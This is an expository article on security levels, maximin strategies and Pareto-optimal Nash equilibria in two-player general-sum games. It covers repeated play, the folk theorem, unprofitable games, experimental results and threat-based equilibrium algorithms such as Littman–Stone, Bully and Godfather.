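# Security levels and Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria in two-player general-sum games: what a learning agent can guarantee

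## Security levels, Pareto-optimal equilibria and repeated play

A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. A player that aims for its security level guards against a hostile partner, while one that aims for a Pareto-optimal equilibrium relies on its partner to play the matching strategy. In games of pure conflict the two aims coincide. In many other games, a good equilibrium gives a player much more than its security level, but neither player can bring it about alone. Researchers in game theory and machine learning have therefore asked what payoff a program can guarantee when it plays the same partner repeatedly and must learn how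 that partner behaves as it plays.

### Games and equilibria

In a two-player game in normal form, each player picks one action from a finite list without seeing the other's choice. The pair of actions determines each player's payoff. The game can be written as a table in which the rows are one player's actions, the columns are the other's, and each cell lists the two payoffs, with the row player's first. If the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, the game is zero-sum. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may clash in some cells and agree in others. Payoffs are measured in units of utility, so a player values a sure 2 the same as an even chance of 0 or 4.

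Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. Player 1's expected payoff is u₁(p, q) when player 1 uses mixed strategy p and player 2 independently uses q. A best response to q is any p that maximises u₁(p, q). A Nash equilibrium is a pair (p, q) in which each strategy is a best response to the other. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players can mix.

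Matching Pennies shows why the proviso matters. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, one player would have done better by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

### The security level

The formula for player 1's security level is

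v₁ = max over p of ( min over q of u₁(p, q) ).

The worst-case payoff of a mixed strategy p is what player 1 gets when the partner plays the strategy that harms player 1 most. A strategy that maximizes this payoff is called a maximin strategy, and the payoff it guarantees, v₁, is also called the maximin value. In Matching Pennies, a player who always shows heads can guarantee only −1, but a player who tosses the coin guarantees 0.

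Finding v₁ is a linear programming problem, and computers solve those quickly even for large tables. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and a number v. The task is to make v as large as possible subject to one constraint for each partner action b:

Σ over a of p(a) · u₁(a, b) ≥ v,

with the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. There is no need to check the partner's mixed strategies separately, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its ingredients and can't fall below the lowest of them. The partner's payoffs appear nowhere in the program. A player who knows its own half of the table can compute its security level without any idea of what the partner wants.

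The lowest payoff the partner can hold player 1 to, if player 1 always responds as well as possible, is min over q of ( max over p of u₁(p, q) ). It can't be lower than v₁, because player 1 responds to a known q instead of committing first. With only pure strategies, the two values can be far apart. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 can guarantee only −1, but the partner can't hold player 1 below 1. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that with mixed strategies the two values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

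It may seem odd that a theorem about zero-sum games should settle anything about general-sum ones. The reason, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains, is that both calculations use only the one player's payoff function. Together they describe a zero-sum game between that player and an imaginary adversary whose payoff is −u₁. The real partner may have quite different interests, but any strategy open to the adversary is open to the partner too, so the guarantee and the threat are both real. (In the language of linear programming, the adversary's problem is the dual of the player's, and the two have the same optimum. With three or more players the equality can fail.)

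The equality is between values. It links player 1's maximin strategy to *player 2's* attack strategy, which holds player 1's best achievable payoff as low as possible. Player 1's own attack strategy is derived from u₂, player 2's payoffs, and in a general-sum game it need not resemble player 1's maximin strategy. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) gives the two strategies separate formulas and uses the maximin strategy for defence and the attack strategy for punishment. Other work uses the word "minimax" for both, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

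In any Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff is at least its security level. An equilibrium strategy is a best response, so it does at least as well against the other player's strategy as a maximin strategy would, and a maximin strategy guarantees at least the security level (v₁ for player 1) against any partner. The security level is only a lower bound, and two players who both use maximin strategies may each receive much more.

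### Three games

*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Powers and Shoham, includes payoff tables for two of the most familiar games in the field. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. It guarantees 1, and no strategy guarantees more, so each player's security level is 1. Defecting is also the attack strategy, since it limits the partner to at most 1. This may be why people who learn game theory from this game tend to confuse protecting themselves with attacking the partner. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player exactly its security level.

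Chicken pulls them apart. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or yield.

| | Dare | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A player who dares with probability p earns 1 − p against a partner who always dares, so any daring lowers the guarantee. The maximin strategy is therefore to always yield, and the security level is again 1. The attack strategy is to always dare. A yielding partner gets 2 − p against a player who dares with probability p, and this reaches its minimum of 1 when p is 1. If both players use their attack strategies, they crash and get 0 each, which is less than either could have guaranteed.

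Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields, and the payoffs are (4, 1) or (1, 4). In the third, each player dares with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3 on average. Two cautious players who both yield get 2 each, more than either earns in the third equilibrium. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* notes more generally that a pair of maximin strategies can be strictly better for both players than a Nash equilibrium.

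The third table is from Crandall's paper on disappointment, where it has the name "Security Game".

| | Column player plays c | Column player plays d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row player plays a** | 0.84, 0.33 | 0.84, 0.00 |
| **Row player plays b** | 0.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.67 |

The row player can guarantee 0.84 by playing a. Action b yields 1.00 or 0, depending on the column player's action, and playing it with any positive probability lowers the guarantee, so the row player's security level is 0.84. The column player gets 0.33 more from c than from d in either row. Its security level is 0.33, its payoff from c against a. Since c is always better for the column player, and a is the row player's best response to c, the only equilibrium is (a, c), with payoffs of (0.84, 0.33).

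Yet both players do better at (b, d), where the payoffs are (1.00, 0.67). To get there, the row player must give up a sure 0.84 for a possible gain of 0.16, and must trust the column player not to switch to c and take 1.00. In a single round, b is the row player's better choice only if the chance of d is above 84 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players face the temptation to switch and the risk that the other will, whereas in the Security Game only the column player is tempted and only the row player is at risk.

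A game's name doesn't determine its payoffs, so whether players of Chicken do better by taking turns or by both holding back depends on the version. In Crandall's version, scaled so that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player gets 0.84 if both hold back, and the payoffs are (1.00, 0.33) or (0.33, 1.00) if only one does. Taking turns at the better role would average 0.665 each, which is less than 0.84. In Powers and Shoham's version, taking turns averages 2.5 and both holding back gives each player only 2.

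### Two meanings of "Pareto-optimal equilibrium"

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for both players and strictly better for at least one. Game theorists prefer this comparison to adding up the payoffs because the players' utilities have no common scale. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a thousand changes neither that player's preferences nor which outcomes dominate which, but it can change which outcome has the highest total.

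The meaning of "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium" depends on which outcomes the equilibrium is compared with. In the stronger sense, no feasible outcome of the game Pareto-dominates the equilibrium. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because mutual cooperation dominates its only equilibrium. The Security Game has none either.

In the weaker sense, an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium dominates it. "Undominated equilibrium" is a less ambiguous name for this. Powers and Shoham use the weaker sense when they set a standard for how well an algorithm should do against a copy of itself. This is a good choice because every finite game has an undominated equilibrium, so the standard always makes sense. The set of equilibria is closed and bounded, so some equilibrium has the highest total payoff. No other equilibrium can dominate it, because one that did would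 have a higher total.

This standard is convenient, but it can be very low. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is undominated because it is the only equilibrium, and the same is true of (a, c) in the Security Game. In both games the undominated equilibrium gives each player exactly its security level. An algorithm proven to reach an undominated equilibrium of the one-round game is therefore guaranteed, in these two games, only what it could have had by playing defensively. In Chicken all three equilibria are undominated, but only (4, 1) and (1, 4) are Pareto-optimal outcomes. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 4/3, which is less than each would get if both yielded.

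Deciding whether a two-player game has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect to find a method that is fast on all large games. A player's security level, by contrast, can be computed with one linear program.

### Playing the same game many times

In a repeated game, the same two players play the same stage game for many rounds and see what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy is then a rule that gives a distribution over actions for every history of play, rather than a single distribution. (Crandall calls the distribution in a single round a "policy" and the rule a "strategy".) The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action.

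Here, as in Powers and Shoham, a player's payoff in the repeated game is its average payoff per round or, if play never ends, the limit of that average. Early losses then have little effect on the payoff in a long game, which suits the study of learning because a learner needs some rounds to find things out. The players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, both would defect in the final round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nothing they did in the round before could change that, so they would defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

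Repeating the game does not change the security level. A player can still average at least v₁ by using its maximin strategy in every round, and the partner can still hold that average to v₁ by using its attack strategy in every round. But repetition makes new outcomes available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players average 3 each, compared with 1 each in the stage equilibrium. In Chicken, players who alternate between (4, 1) and (1, 4) average 2.5 each. If they instead dare independently with the same fixed probability in every round, they can average at most 25/12 each, or about 2.08, with a probability of 1/6. More generally, a payoff pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the cells of the table. Two players can reach any such pair, or come as close to it as they like, by cycling through the cells in the right proportions.

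The folk theorem states that in an infinitely repeated game with average payoffs, the players can sustain any feasible payoff pair above both security levels as a Nash equilibrium. They follow a pattern of play that averages to that pair, and if one player departs from it, the other switches to its attack strategy. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses this threat to compute an equilibrium efficiently. Because payoffs are averages, pairs exactly at a security level can also be sustained, and no equilibrium gives a player less than its security level. So (3, 3) is an equilibrium payoff pair of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, (2.5, 2.5) of repeated Chicken, and (1.00, 0.67) of the repeated Security Game.

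In the repeated game, the two meanings of a Pareto-optimal equilibrium also coincide. If an equilibrium of the repeated game is not a Pareto-optimal outcome, another feasible pair dominates it. That pair is at least as good for both players, so it too lies at or above both security levels, and by the folk theorem it is the payoff of another equilibrium. The first equilibrium is therefore dominated by another equilibrium. It follows that every undominated equilibrium of the repeated game is a Pareto-optimal outcome, so being undominated is a demanding standard there, although it is a low one in the one-round game. The value of a guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether it refers to equilibria of the stage game or of the repeated game.

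The folk theorem doesn't provide a way for two strangers to reach any of these equilibria. There are infinitely many, and the players may prefer different ones. In Chicken, each player prefers the equilibrium in which it dares and the other yields, so if each plays its part in its own favourite, they crash every time. The partner may not even be looking for an equilibrium. It may follow a fixed rule, be another learner whose behaviour changes during play, or be hostile, and the learner has only the partner's past actions as evidence.

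It also has far too many strategies to try. Before the third round of a game with two actions each, 16 histories are possible, and over the first three rounds a strategy has to cover 21 situations in all. That makes 2²¹ deterministic strategies, about two million. A fourth round raises the number to 2⁸⁵, or roughly 4 × 10²⁵. A practical learner must discard nearly all of them. If it looks only at the previous round's actions, 32 deterministic strategies remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these include both tit-for-tat and permanent defection, so the smaller set still allows cooperation and self-defence. A careless choice of which strategies to keep can rule out either. For example, a row player in the Security Game that kept only the strategy of always playing b, hoping for (1.00, 0.67), would cut its guarantee from 0.84 to 0.

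*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) lists what a good reduction of the full strategy set should preserve: Nash equilibria, Pareto optimality, best responses and security. Which of these can a learner guarantee against an unknown partner, and do those guarantees still hold when it considers only a few strategies?

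## A single round: equilibrium strategies that do not secure the equilibrium payoff

A Nash equilibrium never pays a player less than its security level. Let (p\*, q\*) be an equilibrium and let m be a maximin strategy for player 1. Then

u₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ u₁(m, q\*) ≥ min over q of u₁(m, q) = v₁.

The first step holds because p\* is a best response to q\*, and the second is m's guarantee. Neither step bounds what p\* earns against a partner who doesn't play q\*, and that can be much less than v₁.

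### Aumann's game

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a clean example in a comment on other theorists' work, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (Aumann, 1985).

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one player would rather switch actions, so any equilibrium must be mixed, and each player's mix must leave the other indifferent between its two actions. If the column player plays Left with probability q, the row player earns 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom, which are equal when q is 1/2. If the row player plays Top with probability p, the column player earns 6p from Left and 4 − 2p from Right, which are equal when p is 1/2. So in the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, and each earns 3 on average.

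The row player's security level is 3. If it plays Top with probability p, it earns 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, so the maximin mix of 3/4 Top and 1/4 Bottom earns exactly 3 whatever the column player does. The half-half mix earns 4 against Left but only 2 against Right, so it guarantees 2. Similarly, the column player guarantees itself 3 by playing Left with probability 1/4, while its half-half mix guarantees 2.

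If the row player mixes half-half, the column player earns 3 from either action, so it can always play Right and hurt the row player without lowering its own payoff. The drop can be larger in other games. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* analyzes a game that John Harsanyi discussed in 1964, in which a maximin strategy guarantees the row player its equilibrium payoff of 1.5, but its equilibrium strategy earns only 0.4 if the column player picks the wrong action.

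In Aumann's game, the equilibrium payoff and the security level are both 3, and they must be equal. Suppose the row player uses its maximin mix and the column player uses its equilibrium mix. Every row strategy earns the equilibrium payoff against the column player's mix, and the row player's mix earns the security level against every column strategy. The row player's payoff from this pair of strategies therefore equals both values. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, proves a general version by algebra. In a two-by-two game with no dominated actions and no ties between a player's own payoffs, a player whose maximin strategy is mixed has a security level equal to its payoff in the mixed equilibrium. If the row player's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its security level and equilibrium payoff both equal (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

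The condition that the maximin strategy is mixed matters. Tennenholtz gives a counterexample in which the row player's payoffs are 100 and 40 in the top row and 60 and 50 in the bottom row. Always playing the bottom row guarantees 50, and no mixed strategy guarantees more, but the only equilibrium gives the row player 52.

In Aumann's game, the column player's equilibrium strategy is a half-half mix. This mix is also its attack strategy, because it holds the row player to 3, the lowest payoff the column player can force. Whenever an equilibrium pays both players exactly their security levels, each player's equilibrium strategy is an attack strategy. Playing it limits what the other player can earn but does not in itself protect the player's own payoff.

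### Which strategy is rational?

Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable", because equilibrium play gives the players no more than they could have secured alone. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, Harsanyi recommended in 1966 that players of such games use their maximin strategies. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, mainly questioned minimax play in zero-sum games that unfold move by move. They also discussed an unprofitable game similar to Aumann's later one, and did not know what to recommend for it, though maximin seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". He and Harsanyi therefore broadly agreed, and the case against maximin came from equilibrium reasoning.

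The case for maximin is strong in Aumann's game. If the column player mixes half-half, every row strategy earns 3, so the row player loses nothing by playing maximin. If the column player does something else, maximin still earns 3, while the row player's half-half mix earns 2 + 2q. That is only 2.5 if the column player also plays maximin, with q = 1/4.

If two maximin players each knew what the other was doing, both would have a reason to change. The row player could earn 3.5 by always playing Top, and the column player could earn 4.5 by always playing Left. But if both changed, the row player would get only 2. Maximin therefore stops being good advice for both players once they expect each other to follow it. The half-half mix has a small advantage here too, because it earns more than maximin against a partner who leans towards Left, which is the best response to maximin.

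If the players' strategies are common knowledge, only the equilibrium gives neither player a reason to deviate. This doesn't explain why a player should believe that its partner will play its part. The usual answer is that each player's choice rests on a belief about the other's, but Aumann wrote in a later article that this will strike many people as circular: "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He argued that equilibrium makes sense if the players have some specific reason to know each other's strategies. Even that isn't enough in the 1985 game, because a row player who knows that the column player is mixing half-half is indifferent between all its own strategies and has no positive reason to mix half-half in return.

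Ismail shows that adding one action to a game can weaken the case for maximin. The example starts with an unprofitable game with equilibrium payoffs of 3 and 4, then gives both players an extra action called "trick". Trick always pays its user 0. The other player gets 0 if it also plays trick and loses a tiny amount if it doesn't. The old equilibrium survives, because neither player would swap 3 or 4 for 0. But each player's security level falls to 0, and the only maximin strategy is now to play trick. A maximin player therefore gives up the chance of a good payoff to avoid a tiny loss, which its partner could inflict only by giving up its own good payoff. Ismail proposes judging an agreed pair of strategies by each player's worst payoff if the partner either keeps to the agreement or makes a change that benefits the partner.

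A change to a game's payoffs can alter a player's security level without altering anyone's best responses. In Aumann's game, suppose the row player receives 2 more whenever the column player plays Left, and 2 less whenever it plays Right. The row player can't influence that choice in a single round, so its comparison between Top and Bottom stays the same. The only equilibrium is still half-half, and it still pays 3. But the row player can now guarantee itself 2 by always playing Top, while its half-half mix guarantees only 0. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* uses similar adjustments to make equilibrium payoffs secure. For any equilibrium of any two-player game, they can produce a game with the same best responses in which that equilibrium keeps its payoffs and every maximin strategy guarantees them. Whether equilibrium play is worth its risk therefore depends on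 features of the payoffs that don't affect best responses.

With more than two actions, two maximin players can both do better than in any equilibrium, which is impossible in two-by-two games. In one three-by-three game from the same paper, the only equilibrium gives each player 5.75, while two maximin players get 6.125 each. The maximin strategy guarantees 5.5 and the equilibrium strategy only 2.5. The paper suggests that maximin may have a poor reputation because nearly all the familiar examples are two-by-two.

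*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise in which a player assumes that its partner is rational with a specified probability and might otherwise do anything. Every normal-form game has a safe equilibrium, but computing one is hard in general, and the player still has to decide how likely its partner is to be rational.

### What people do in unprofitable games

Neither maximin nor equilibrium play predicts behaviour well in experiments. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game. Their relative success depended on that risk, and subjects did not settle on either strategy as they gained experience.

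Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, used a simpler game.

| | Gamble | Safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player who chooses Safe always earns 1. In the only equilibrium, each player gambles with probability 1/2 and also averages 1. Thirty undergraduates, 15 in each role, played the game for 200 rounds. They faced each other for the first 23 rounds. Then, without knowing it, each played against a computer that gambled with probability 1/2.

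Over the last 100 rounds, Shachat and Swarthout could reject the equilibrium rate of gambling for 21 of the 30 subjects. Sixteen gambled significantly less than half the time, which they count as movement towards maximin. This test is lenient, since a subject who gambled in 37 of the 100 rounds would pass it, whereas a maximin player would never gamble. The subjects also gave up nothing by playing safe, because every choice earned an average of 1 against the computer. So the experiment doesn't show how much of their average earnings they would have given up for safety.

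Another 30 subjects played a zero-sum game, in which the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same. The researchers rejected the predicted rate for 20 of them. People evidently find it hard to mix in equilibrium proportions even when the equilibrium strategy is also the safe one, so the unprofitable game's special structure can explain only part of the result.

In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, Noussair and Willinger (2011) let subjects choose the probabilities directly, so that being bad at randomising could not affect their choices. These choices were still far from both the equilibrium and the maximin strategies. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players favour better actions but sometimes make mistakes, predicted the average choices well.

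Learning need not settle the question either. *Learning in unprofitable games* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 2025) is a mathematical study of a class of three-by-three games under several standard models of learning and evolution. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable resting point. Depending on the game and the model, play could approach a mixed equilibrium, move away from it or circle around it.

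### Competitive safety analysis

Someone designing a program to interact with unknown agents may care less about which strategy is rational than about how much payoff the program must give up for a guarantee. Tennenholtz measures this by dividing a player's lowest equilibrium payoff by the payoff it can guarantee. In a family of games with more and more players, a strategy is "C-competitive" if this ratio is at most C in the limit. A ratio of 1 means that the player can guarantee its lowest equilibrium payoff.

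In the main example, two players each choose between a fast and a slow communication line. The fast line is worth 1 to a player who has it alone, and the slow line is worth α, a number between 0.5 and 1. If both players choose the same line, each gets half its value. With α = 0.8, a player in the mixed equilibrium chooses the fast line two-thirds of the time and earns 2/3 on average. The maximin strategy chooses it four-ninths of the time and guarantees the same average.

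The maximin strategy matches only the payoff of the mixed equilibrium, the worst of the game's three equilibria, so a ratio of 1 is not evidence that a safe player is close to a Pareto-optimal outcome. In each of the other two equilibria, which are pure, one player takes the fast line and earns 1 while the other takes the slow line and earns 0.8. Both earn more than in the mixed equilibrium. If they played repeatedly and took turns on the fast line, each would average 0.9.

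With a large number n of players, each line's value is divided equally among its users. In equilibrium the players spread themselves so that both lines pay about (1 + α)/n. A cautious player can choose the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line otherwise. The worst case is then an even split of the other players between the lines, which leaves the cautious player with about 4α/((1 + α)n). Dividing the equilibrium payoff by this gives

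(1 + α)² / 4α.

For α between 0.5 and 1, the ratio is at most 9/8, so the player can guarantee at least eight-ninths of the equilibrium payoff. If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, Tennenholtz has the player always choose the fast line when α is below 1/3, which keeps the ratio to at most 4/3. With more than two lines, one strategy achieves a ratio of at most the average speed of the lines divided by the slowest speed. This bound is weak when one line is very slow, though another strategy might do better.

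A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid gives a less favourable ratio. If the bidders' valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a player in a two-bidder auction can guarantee half its equilibrium payoff. As the number of bidders grows, the guaranteed fraction falls towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Here the safe strategy and the equilibrium strategy are the same. The guarantee assumes that rivals never bid more than the item is worth to them. A rival willing to lose money could outbid the player every time, reducing its payoff to zero.

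The ratio has no upper limit across two-player games in general, even when each player has only two actions and neither is dominated. Suppose player 1 wins Matching Pennies by matching, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and player 1 gets an extra 99 whenever its partner shows heads. The bonus doesn't affect either player's best responses, so both still choose heads half the time in the only equilibrium, and player 1 earns 50 on average. But a partner who always shows tails can limit player 1 to a payoff of 1, which player 1 can guarantee by always showing tails. The ratio is therefore 50, and increasing the bonus raises it without limit.

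Such ratios depend on where the payoff scale puts zero. Adding 100 to all of player 1's payoffs in this game leaves its preferences unchanged but lowers the ratio from 50 to about 1.5. In the communication example, zero has a natural meaning, which is that no message gets through. In an abstract game it usually has none, so the difference between the equilibrium payoff and the security level is a safer measure of what a cautious player might be giving up. That difference is 49 in both versions of the pennies game.

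## Equilibria built from threats: the Littman–Stone algorithm and its extension

In 2003, Littman and Stone first presented an algorithm based on the folk theorem and its threat of punishment. Given both players' payoffs, it finds an equilibrium of the repeated game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

### From payoff tables to an equilibrium

The algorithm first computes both players' security levels and attack strategies by solving one zero-sum game for each player's payoffs. If the players can't agree, they can fall back on their security levels, (v₁, v₂).

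The algorithm next searches for a feasible payoff pair that beats this fallback for both players. The feasible payoff pairs form a polygon, and each corner is a cell of the payoff table. Every Pareto-optimal payoff pair is a corner or a point on the edge between two corners, so the players never need to mix more than two cells. A program can therefore try every pair of cells. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 cells and 4,950 pairs.

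Usually many feasible payoff pairs beat the fallback, and the program has to choose one. According to *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011), the Littman–Stone algorithm computes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over their security levels. A later extension uses the egalitarian point, which maximises the smaller of the two gains. Both rules select (3, 3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma and (2.5, 2.5) in Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, where the players reach it by taking turns to dare. In the Security Game both select (1.00, 0.67), although the row player gains only 0.16 and the column player gains 0.34. The row player already gets its highest possible payoff there, so no other pair could raise the smaller gain.

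The two rules can disagree when the players' payoffs are on different scales. Multiplying player 1's payoffs in Chicken by ten doesn't change its preferences, and the players still take equal turns under the Nash bargaining solution. But player 1 now dares in only one round out of 11 at the egalitarian point, because each of its gains is numerically ten times as large. The egalitarian rule therefore makes most sense when both players' payoffs are in the same unit, such as money.

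The program then turns the chosen pair into a cycle of joint actions. A mix of two-thirds of one cell and one-third of another, for example, becomes two rounds of the first and one of the second. Some mixes need a long cycle, but each player can track its position with a counter, so the strategies still have short descriptions.

The last ingredient is the punishment. If a player departs from the cycle, the other uses its attack strategy for N rounds, and then both resume where they left off. Suppose a player averages t in the cycle, has a security level of v, and can gain at most G in a single round by departing. Each punished round costs it at least t − v on average, so the threat works if

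N · (t − v) > G.

In the Security Game, the column player gains 0.33 by departing from (1.00, 0.67). The row player then attacks by playing a, which limits the column player to 0.33, or 0.34 less than its target. One round of punishment is just enough to deter the column player, which would average 0.665 instead of 0.67 if it deviated whenever it could. The row player still earns 0.84 while punishing, only 0.16 less than its target.

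One round of punishment is also enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who deviates gains 1 and then loses 2. Taking turns in Chicken needs no punishment, since a player who dares out of turn crashes and gets 0 instead of 1.

A margin of 0.01 may be too small for a partner that misjudges its payoffs or learns slowly. Crandall increases the margin with a "guilt" score, which tracks how much a partner has gained by departing and adds an extra 0.1 at the start. The punishment lasts until the score falls to zero. In the Security Game, the column player's score starts at 0.43, falls to 0.09 after one punished round and reaches zero after the second.

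Punishing can reduce a player's own payoff more than it does in the Security Game, so the other player might suspect a bluff. But a few rounds of low payoffs don't affect a long-run average. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes the algorithm's output as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the strategies remain in equilibrium after any history of play, including one that calls for punishment. Duke University's lecture slides, *repeated games*, give a simpler method without this property. The players can settle on any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both at least their security levels, such as the result of both playing maximin, and they punish any departure forever. The threat can therefore sustain a poor outcome, such as a payoff of 1 for each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players choose that as their target.

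### When the players have nothing to gain from each other

In some games, no feasible pair of payoffs beats the fallback for both players. Zero-sum games are the obvious case, and in them any pair of maximin strategies is an equilibrium. In other games of this kind, such a pair need not be an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 gets 0 in every cell. Player 1 gets 1 from Top whatever player 2 does, and Bottom gives player 1 0 against Left and 2 against Right. Player 1's maximin strategy is Top. Every strategy is maximin for player 2, including Right, but player 1 does better against Right by playing Bottom.

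The remedy is for player 1 to play its best response. Player 1 then gets more than its security level, and player 2 gets exactly its security level. If player 2 could gain by deviating, a cycle that included an occasional deviation would give both players more than their security levels. But no such cycle exists in these games, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

### Milder threats

An attack strategy imposes the harshest punishment available, which is often harsher than necessary. *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) uses this fact to avoid linear programming, which can be slow in very large games. Its algorithm picks a few of each player's actions at random and has the player punish by mixing evenly over them. It computes the most the other player could earn under that punishment, then searches the payoff table for a cell that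 gives each player at least as much as they could earn while being punished.

If all the payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an even mix over enough actions limits the other player to little more than 1/2. Roughly a quarter of the cells give both players more than 1/2, so the scan soon finds one. In tests on two-player games, the method was faster than linear programming on eight families of games and slower on ten. It does badly on zero-sum games, where an equilibrium must give each player exactly its security level and a random punishment is rarely harsh enough.

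### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, had earlier studied two strategies for leading a partner that learns. In one, which they called Bully, a player works out the partner's best response to each action the player could take, then always plays the action that gives the player the highest payoff given that response.

Bully dares in Chicken and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Security Game, its action depends on its role. A row player using Bully plays a, because the column player's best response to either row is c. A column player using Bully always plays d, since the row player's best response is b. This leads to (1.00, 0.67) without any threat. But if the row player sticks to a, the column player gets 0, less than its security level of 0.33.

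The other strategy, Godfather, relies on a threat. A player using it picks a cell that gives both players more than their security levels and plays its own part of that cell in the first round. After that, it plays its part if the partner played theirs in the previous round, and otherwise uses its attack strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

Littman and Stone tested both strategies against Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. One version of the learner had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last action. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the scores are averages over the last 5,000.

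In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, Godfather averaged 2.95 against the learner with memory. It averaged only 1.38 against the learner without memory, because a threat works only on a partner that can connect a punishment with its own earlier defection. Bully averaged about 1.2 against both learners.

Bully did better than Godfather in a version of Chicken where each player gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. Bully averaged about 3.37 against either learner, while Godfather averaged 2.85 and 2.95. But two players using Bully would both dare in every round and get 1 each, although each could have guaranteed itself 1.5 by yielding.

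Godfather's punishment lasts only one round if the partner then returns to its part, which isn't always enough to deter deviation. In Powers and Shoham's Chicken, Godfather's target must be the cell where both players yield and get 2, as no other cell gives both of them more than their security levels. The partner gains 2 by daring and loses only 1 in a punished round. Its best response is to dare in every other round and yield while Godfather punishes it, for an average of 2.5. The player using Godfather also averages 2.5, so taking turns is better for both players than Godfather's target. Keeping the partner to (2, 2) would take three punished rounds, since two would leave it indifferent.

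### Games with many states

The Littman–Stone algorithm needs the whole payoff table, which is impractical if each round is itself a long game. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012; first appeared in 2008) extends the method to stochastic games, in which the players move between states. Every round begins in the same state. At each step both players choose an action, and their joint choice determines the payoffs and the chances of moving to each state. The round continues after each step with probability γ, so it lasts 20 steps on average if γ is 0.95. A player's payoff for the round is the sum of its payoffs over all the steps.

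Even if the players use only strategies that fix one action for each state, the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, FolkEgal, avoids listing them. It treats the two players as a single decision-maker that chooses both actions and receives w times player 1's payoff plus 1 − w times player 2's. This is a Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently. For each weight w, the solution gives a payoff pair on the outer edge of the feasible set.

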